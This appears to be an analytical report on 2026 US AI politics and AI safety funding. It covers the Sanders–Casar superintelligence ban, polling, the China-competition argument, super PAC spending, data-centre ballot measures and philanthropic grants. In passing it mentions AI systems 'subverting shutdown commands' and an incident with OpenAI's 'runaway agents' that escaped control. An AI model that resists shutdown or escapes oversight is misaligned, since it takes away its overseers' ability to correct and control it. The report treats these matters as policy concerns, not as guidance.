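On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

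The ban would cover more than what most researchers call superintelligence. It would include AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow a government, but also systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands", which fairly modest systems might be able to do. The bill is also stricter than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which set conditions for lifting its prohibition.

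Six days after the announcement, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. Common Dreams doesn't say who paid for the poll. It paraphrases the question as a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently, but doesn't give the exact wording or say whether respondents heard about the prison terms or any argument against the bill.

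These gaps matter because support for a pause varies so much with the choices offered, as the Politico and Quinnipiac polls showed in the same month. The bill also combines a pause and a ban, so the 68% may include people who liked only one of them. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) tested competing approaches in June and found that most voters preferred safety measures to either a ban or no rules. Many of the 68% probably preferred this bill to nothing. The 9-point gap between the parties is more informative, since it suggests that Republican voters didn't reject the idea merely because Sanders proposed it. Coxon's resignation can't explain much of the result, because he announced it only the day before the poll came out.

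Even Democratic politicians were wary of a pause on AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely presidential candidates were avoiding the question in August. In March, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had dismissed a moratorium as "idiocy" because China would move faster. Voters who wanted a pause therefore had few candidates to choose from in either party.

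### The argument from competition with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's answer on September 8, the day Coxon resigned. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. If China pulled ahead, he added, "nothing else matters". The argument is that the United States would lose its lead if it paused, that China would not agree to pause too, and that losing the lead would be worse than the danger from AI.

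The first step is sound for a long pause by one country. The Sanders–Casar bill would seek international agreements, but its domestic pause wouldn't wait for them, so Bessent's objection applies to it. The second step is less certain. Chinese scientists have joined Western colleagues in proposing limits on self-improving AI, and in late September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though both are a long way from a pause. The last step depends on how large the risk of losing control is, because if a superintelligence escaped everyone's control, it would make little difference which country had built it.

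Trump has also argued that the US doesn't need to cooperate while it is ahead, saying after the talks with China that he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". Combined with the argument that the US can't risk slowing down when it is behind, this would rule out an agreement at any time. But a country usually has more to offer, and can delay with less risk, when it is ahead.

The argument is much weaker against safety rules that don't stop development. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead, and a law delays the release of every model by one month for testing. If they can work on the next model during the tests, their lead falls to eight months and stays there, because the delays don't add up. A rule that made development a fifth slower would shrink their lead by a month every five months and erase it in just under four years. Rivalry with China is therefore a serious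 reason to hesitate over a lasting slowdown, but not over audits or incident reports.

Leading the Future, the largest industry campaign group, also applies the argument to state laws. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that a patchwork of them would "slow us in the race against China", according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Complying with several different laws takes time, but one federal law as strict as the strictest state law would also solve that problem.

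### The White House accord

Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House on September 29, after promising earlier that day to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Among them, Amodei, Musk and Altman had all called for more time for safety, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the danger, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

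The meeting produced a voluntary accord, which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) describe in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check whether they work, and a committee on each board to review the audits. Trump signed it along with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. He called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the industry.

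The accord responded to public concern, and it says that turning the steps into law "over time" might make sense. But the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, and Anthropic had shown in February how easily a company can drop a voluntary promise. Amodei said after the meeting that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". An auditor who checks a company's own controls also can't tell the public whether those controls are strict enough.

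The administration had used the same approach in June, when Trump signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Companies could choose whether to take part, according to Newsday. The White House reviewed the testing framework with the companies in August but wouldn't publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’*. Private testing may catch dangerous models, but voters can't use it to judge whether the government or the companies are doing enough.

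### Low salience and distrust of both parties

In a poll earlier in the year, only about one voter in twenty named AI as one of their top two issues. When so few people vote on an issue, a candidate can oppose a large majority on it and still win, as a hypothetical district shows. Of its 1,000 voters, 700 want a federal safety law and 300 don't, so the law would pass by 400 votes in a referendum. But only 60 of them will choose a candidate based on the law. If those 60 divide in the same way as everyone else, a candidate who opposes the law loses 42 votes and gains 18. The candidate could make up the net loss of 24 votes, or 2.4% of the total, with a better position on petrol prices or a well-funded advertising campaign.

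AI did not become a leading campaign issue after the September warnings either. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was "rarely the headline issue". In July, the centre-left think tank Third Way had surveyed 1,000 registered voters about technology and found that they worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families, as Whittaker (2026) reports in *Proceed with Caution*. Politicians could respond to those worries with rules on chatbots for children, without acting on superintelligence.

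Voters also had little reason to think that changing the party in power would help. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 20% said Republicans were better at dealing with AI, 19% said Democrats were, 33% said neither party was good at it, and 24% saw no difference, according to The Greek Courier (2026). However, distrust explains less than low salience, because a party that voters don't trust on AI has a chance to win their trust. Democrats had such an opening, since 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the poll reported in Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

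The parties' voters were also closer on AI than on most subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. Democrats and Republicans differed least on AI regulation, by 65 percentage points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. That gap is still very large, but it measures loyalty to two politicians rather than disagreement about rules. In the same survey, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so hostility between the parties' voters is a poor explanation for the lack of a law.

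### Economic dependence on AI

Rugaber and colleagues point out that spending on data centres has sped up economic growth and raised share prices, which has made better-off Americans richer and more willing to spend. A government that stopped AI development would risk these gains shortly before an election. That risk would matter to any president, and it probably influenced Trump, who gave this reason openly when he praised the executives for producing "unbelievable growth".

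Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. Smith and her co-authors connect the fall with the Democrats' victory, though investors may have been thinking about taxes or data centres as much as safety rules. The sell-off came too late to explain why Congress didn't act before the election, but it may make the new majority more cautious about regulating AI. Like the argument about China, the economic argument is far stronger against a pause than against audits, which cost very little compared with a new data centre.

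### Campaign spending and its results

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants one national framework, which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and it has ties to Brockman. The Public First network favours safety rules and has fought preemption. It includes a non-profit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors, and three super PACs that support Republicans, Democrats or both, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

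The totals below come from Citation Needed's tracker of technology companies' political spending and from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The second tracker stops in June, so Public First's final spending was probably higher.

| Network | Money received | Money spent | Best-known race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | $37.3 million in 239 payments | Against Alex Bores in New York | Bores lost |
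| Public First | $50 million, of which $20 million came from Anthropic | $18.9 million by June | For Bores | Bores lost |
| Meta's committees | At least $65 million | $1.9 million by June | State races in Texas and Illinois | Not reported |

Other counts of Leading the Future's funds differ. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that the group had raised over $100 million. That figure may include pledges or money for its non-profit arm, Build American AI, which keeps its donors secret. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* traced $50.1 million of Leading the Future's money to technology and AI corporations. These corporations gave another $6 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump.

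The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Supporters of AI safety spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026), but a day before the vote the anonymous tracker showed only $10.8 million from Public First's Democratic committee. Either other groups supplied the rest or Fortune's figure is too high. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote and promised not to take his "cues" from either side.

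In November the industry did worse. Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms. They won every race that was already safe for their candidates (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). They lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, having spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve and $28.3 million on the winning side (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The AI super PACs' biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they supported (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

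Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won both chambers, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements, and White's totals don't separate AI money from cryptocurrency money. The results do show that tens of millions of dollars couldn't protect the industry's preferred candidates from a bad year for their party.

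Spending could still have influenced Congress without winning elections, because a member who sees $8 million spent to defeat one critic of the industry may decide not to criticize it. But the industry didn't get what it wanted most, which was preemption. Congress refused it twice in 2025 and did not pass it in 2026 despite the super PACs' spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Industry money may help explain why Congress didn't pass safety rules, but it can't explain the whole stalemate, because Congress didn't pass the industry's preferred policy either.

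### Local votes on data centres

On November 3 some Americans could vote directly on data centres, AI's physical infrastructure. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures in 10 states that would restrict them, and nearly all went against the industry. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B. These voters didn't have to rank data centres above inflation or choose a party they trusted, so the two problems that weakened public opinion's influence in Congress didn't apply.

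Anger about data centres also helped Democrats in some important races, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. In late 2025, when Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a national moratorium on data centres, most Democrats who were asked about it rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum wanted pauses in their own states.

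These votes don't show what people think about superintelligence, since someone who wants it as soon as possible could still vote against a data centre that is noisy or raises electricity bills. Local opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. When a national survey asked people for their main objection to data centres, 18% named water, 18% energy and 14% wider environmental damage, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. Only 14% named negative views of AI itself, which could mean fear for their jobs or dislike of AI-generated videos.

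Changes over time support this reading. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 percentage points, to 61%, in a few months of 2026, while broader views of AI stayed stable. If fear of AI were driving the opposition, views of AI should have worsened too.

The votes could still slow the development of superintelligence, which needs enormous computing power, or just move it, since companies can build data centres in another county or country. Trump has suggested that continued opposition would force data centres overseas. He also said the companies had agreed to reduce energy costs or give more money to local schools. Those concessions could satisfy many who voted against data centres, but they wouldn't address the fear of losing control of AI.

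### What policy professionals think

Many people who work on national security are more cautious than Bessent. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 practitioners about the military, intelligence and security uses of AI. They borrowed an idea from Arthur Compton, a physicist who in 1942 had to decide what chance of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable in an atomic bomb test. Respondents estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe and gave the highest risk they would accept. For a majority, the estimate equalled or exceeded that limit.

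That majority can include respondents with very different opinions, such as one who sees a 1% risk and accepts up to 1%, and one who sees a 30% risk and accepts the same amount. The respondents also leaned towards safety over speed and wouldn't have made highly autonomous, general-purpose systems a priority. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey. The organisers chose the sample size to avoid a bias in either direction, but a larger sample doesn't remove non-response bias. The survey is good evidence that the China argument hasn't persuaded everyone in the field, but it doesn't show that most of them would slow down while China carried on.

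The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what AI and its regulation would look like in 2035. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI, according to Brandt and Segal in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Three quarters thought that companies and other non-state groups would gain leverage over governments, and many feared that AI companies would gain power over the officials meant to oversee them. The experts thought a binding agreement was most likely to come through a deal between the United States and China. Trump said he saw no reason to pursue such a deal while the United States was ahead.

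More than 70% of the CFR experts also thought that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The incident with OpenAI's runaway agents has already partly tested that forecast, and the federal government responded with a voluntary accord. An accident that killed people would put far more pressure on Congress. It might also lead to a hurried law aimed at whatever had just gone wrong, when a more capable system might be dangerous in other ways.

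## Funding and choice of research topics

Fear of superintelligence has motivated some of the funding for AI safety research and for two of the companies trying to build superintelligence. The first grant programme for academic work on AI safety gave out about $7 million in 2015. In 2026 the main philanthropic funders expected to give about $1.8 billion, while Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its stock market listing. Funders' own documents show that worry about superintelligence explains much of the growth in philanthropic funding. But worried donors fund very different things depending on their other beliefs, such as whether anyone could slow the AI companies down.

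### The 2015 safety grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk, who attended, gave the institute $10 million for such research. Most of the money was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to a notice from CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised.

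The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes how nearly 300 teams applied for grants and 37 won them. Some winners studied superintelligence directly. A researcher at MIRI worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total awarded, for a policy research centre. Many others studied topics that would interest someone with no fear of superintelligence, such as robots that explain their decisions, human control of weapons, and AI's effects on the economy.

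Musk's gift provided $6 million for this first round. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision in unusual detail, so these grants are a good case for testing whether concern about AI led to funding.

The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced funding. Musk made his gift after the letter came out and cited the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March, about two months before it told the institute to expect at least $1 million. However, the institute that received the money had also collected the researchers' signatures. The letter showed that many researchers thought safety worth studying,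 but they had signed it at the request of an organisation that wanted to fund such studies.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons deserve more trust than Musk's because it published them with potentially embarrassing facts. It admitted that the research might contribute nothing useful. It found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's estimate had implied. It also disclosed that Nate Soares, whose organisation had submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Its main aim was to build a research field. It wanted the programme as a whole to go well, partly so that talented applicants wouldn't lose interest in AI safety after a rejection. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic six years later, was one of the advisers who reviewed the applications.

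The most plausible rival explanation is that the researchers would have done the same work without these grants. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects, but probably not most, would have found other funding. Personal ties may also have helped some applicants, but they can't explain why a funder would set up a safety programme.

Concern about AI best explains why the programme existed, but practical rules also influenced which projects it funded. Musk's money had to be paid out in three equal yearly amounts, so every one-year project would have left some of the later years' money unspent. Open Philanthropy's contribution made short projects easier to fund. The organisers also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this advice had put off some leading institutions and helped to explain why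 the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind today's most capable models.

### Did money create the concern?

Sceptics can object that philanthropic funders produced the alarm they now cite, because they pay people to study a danger, those people become the recognised experts on it, and the funders then point to expert opinion as a reason to give more. Something like this loop exists. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives as its first reason for urgency that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. It also announces $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the pace of AI progress.

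Concern about superintelligent AI predates the funding, though. Donald Michie's colleagues were divided over it in the early 1970s. Some of the most alarmed people today are well-paid employees of AI companies who don't need grants. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even researchers who had thought little about the subject shared the typical estimate of the danger. Coefficient Giving also cites the growth of AI companies' revenues and the spread of coding agents, which outsiders can check without relying on anyone it funds.

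Grants haven't reliably led researchers to agree with their funders. Thomas Dietterich won a grant in 2015 to work on AI systems that can cope with situations their designers didn't foresee, and later dismissed AI Impacts' survey as alarmist. Vincent Conitzer, who won one for a system that makes moral judgements, was asking in 2026 whether recursive self-improvement is safe.

These replies show that funding did not create the concern, though it has probably made it more visible. Without grants, fewer people could study the danger full time, and journalists and legislators would have fewer experts to consult.

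### Two companies founded on concern

Musk's next big gift for the same cause went to an organisation that would build AI. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new research company. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". Donors committed $1 billion, although the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Judging by a comparison in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Musk gave around $40 million, about four times what he had given for safety research.

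OpenAI's founders wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Their main safeguard was its non-profit status, meant to free it from the need to make money. By 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its founding statement has also changed. The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reads that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", while the version now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible". The removal of "safely" proves little about the company's priorities, but it is a reason to check founding promises against the original text.

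Eleven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving.

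Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need an organisation that builds large models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. The company acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", because research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It also wrote that if alignment proved unsolvable, its role would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm.

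A company can raise far more than a charity because even people who do not share its founders' fears may invest for a return. But investors will also want products. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round, and Amazon and Google later invested billions. Concern about safety is a better explanation for the founders' departure from OpenAI than for the investment that has kept Anthropic growing.

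### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to that amount. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

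The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% of that amount every year or 5% a year for four years. Suppose OpenAI started with 100 units a year and doubled its capacity every year. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. The team would get 80 of them (5.3%) if the promise meant 20% of the original 100 units every year, and 20 (1.3%) if it meant 5% a year.

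A later New Yorker investigation found that the team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI has said that the promise was meant for safety work across the company, not just one team. If so, the team's share is a poor measure of whether OpenAI kept its promise, but the company presented the promise as proof of its commitment to the problem this team worked on.

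The team published some research, including a well-known paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The team's experience shows that a company can think a problem vital and still deny it the resources it needs when products need the same chips. A grant is safer in this respect because the funder can't easily take the money back for another use.

### How the same fear funds opposite projects

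Jaan Tallinn has funded a wide range of responses to AI risk. He led Anthropic's first investment round, and he finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work to reduce existential risks. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field, his priorities for the fund include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. A strict speed limit would constrain AI developers, including Anthropic.

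These choices can be consistent. In 2021 a donor could believe that someone would build superintelligence and that a careful company would do it more safely. The same donor might now think the race has become too fast for any company to be careful. Tallinn could also be hedging, since he can support several approaches without knowing which will work.

What donors fund can depend as much on when they expect superintelligence as on how much they fear it. Suppose Diana thinks that alignment researchers need 15 years to make superintelligence safe. If she expects it in 20 years, she should fund the researchers. If she expects it in five, they will finish ten years too late, and she should fund a campaign for delay instead, unless more money would make the research much faster. Fear of superintelligence led OpenAI to set up its Superalignment team to do alignment research. When the team was announced,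 Shapira argued from the same fear for a delay, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

Other donors fear that a few countries or companies will decide everyone's future. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, for instance by testing models or verifying agreements. Coefficient Giving also funds work on less speculative harms. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's plan to spend $10–30 million on making sure advances in AI benefit people's health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

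*AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) describes how 355 machine-learning researchers divided their probabilities between good and bad outcomes from AI. Grace warned against assuming that those who expected disaster wanted more safety research, because some might think the situation hopeless.

Researchers can support safety research without much fear of disaster. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give safety research higher priority, while 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So at least about 12% wanted higher priority for safety research but thought such an outcome less than 5% likely. Funders can therefore recruit grantees who don't share their fears, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2015.

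### Philanthropic funding in 2026

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new researchers, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. It gave two reasons for the increase: its staff had come to expect powerful AI sooner, and they wanted safety organisations, which need time to hire and plan, to grow before newly rich AI employees started giving money away.

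The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates how much the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. The last column shows why the 2026 figures are uncertain.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast is similar |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice the growth in its total from January to June |
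| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess based on $130 million in grants so far |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its stated plan of $20–40 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million | Mostly estimates |
| Total | About $555 million | About $1.8 billion | Sum of the rows |

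The total counts some money twice, because some of these funders give through one another. It also leaves out many unpublished grants and all spending by governments and AI companies. But a threefold increase in one year is too large for these problems to explain.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, of up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how much it hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution will use AI systems to help prove mathematical results about alignment, or to find out why such proofs are hard. It is pursuing this work because it fears that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and because AI has only recently become good enough to help with the theory.

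The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving approved another grant within 12 days, giving the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to draw mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Such speed makes sense if superintelligence is close. But it gives grantmakers less time to notice a weak plan, and slower decisions would have done little harm if superintelligence is decades away.

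*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that money is no longer the main limit on AI safety work. It suggests that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has a reason to stress how much one employee matters, but Coefficient Giving also names staff time as its main constraint. If staff time is the main constraint, doubling donations would not double the amount of useful research.

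### Public money and the renamed institutes

Britain has the best-known public programme for alignment research, the Alignment Project, which the government's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. It has awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also supported the programme. More than 800 teams applied, according to Griffin (2026) in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. About one in 13 succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015.

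British ministers justified this spending by citing AI's potential benefits as well as its risks. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". When the project began, the UK government also argued that solving alignment would keep Britain competitive. These reasons could justify the same grants even to a minister who did not fear superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, gave a reason closer to the philanthropists' when he called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time.

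The institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said then that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Some critics saw this as a retreat from safety. The institute did retreat from present harms such as discrimination, but it launched its alignment fund after the change. AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* restates the old questions about loss of control in terms of national security: how to prevent AI systems from acting in ways that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt to.

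The UK AI Security Institute also continued to fund some research on AI's wider effects on society. It awarded another £4 million to 20 projects on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other critical systems depend on AI (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*).

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, the department criticised regulation and told the centre to promote American innovation and resist burdensome foreign rules. It also told the centre to keep testing models for demonstrable dangers. The examples included help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

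American testing continued. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Britain regained access after 17 days. The institute has no legal power to demand models, so it depends on the goodwill of companies that also help pay for its grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it should concentrate on work only it can do and avoid becoming a research funder.

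In October the British government allocated another £120 million to the institute for testing, research and standards, and £165 million to protection against biological threats from AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). American public grants for AI safety research have been small by comparison. One of the main programmes, at the National Science Foundation with Open Philanthropy as a partner, awarded $10.9 million in 2023. Philanthropists' worries can therefore influence government funding as well as the work of charities.

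### How much AI work is about safety?

Estimates of safety's share of funding depend on what people count and what they compare it to. There are three plausible figures for Coefficient Giving alone in 2025. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for prospective trainees, lists more than $150 million in grants from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million also includes security and training, and the bulletin reached $400 million by adding up published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, puts the organization's giving across all causes at over $1 billion.

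The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI articles published from 2017 to 2022 were about safety.

| What the estimate measures | Share for safety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical grants as a share of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total | About 15% | Security, training and policy |
| Coefficient Giving's own, broader count for 2025 | At most 35% | AI policy |
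| Published grants from two of its funds in 2025 | About 40% | Unpublished grants |
| OpenAI's computing power for Superalignment | 1–2% | Its other safety teams |
| AI research articles, 2017–2022 | About 2% | Work that companies don't publish |

The first three rows measure one donor's priorities and the last two measure the balance of AI work, so 40% and 2% are both accurate. None of the rows gives safety's share of all spending on AI. Calculating that share would require AI companies to report their safety budgets separately and to agree on what belongs in them.

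It would be hard to agree on how much of a company's research counts as safety research. Anthropic divides its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Alignment capabilities are methods that make models more helpful and honest, which often makes them more profitable. Alignment science tests whether those methods really work. If a company spent $700 million on capabilities, $250 million on alignment capabilities and $50 million on alignment science, it could claim that 30% of its research was for safety. A critic who counted only work with no obvious commercial use would say 5%.

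### Safety money that depends on AI companies

The next large source of safety funding may be the success of AI companies. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. If the founders gave away 5% of their pledge each year and 10% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, as much as all the funders in the bulletin gave in 2025.

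Most of this money hasn't arrived yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare.

Funding from AI wealth also creates a conflict of interest. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's runaway agents, and hopes that new donors will come from companies like OpenAI. Donors could reduce the conflict by giving their shares away outright, but a charity that keeps the shares still benefits from a high price, as any other investor would. A crash in AI shares would also reduce funding for many safety organisations at once, perhaps just after an accident that made their work more urgent.

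Such money may favour research over restrictions. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. The founders and employees can still support political campaigns with their own money, and Anthropic has funded Public First. But AI shareholders who fund a campaign to slow AI down will probably lose money if the campaign succeeds.
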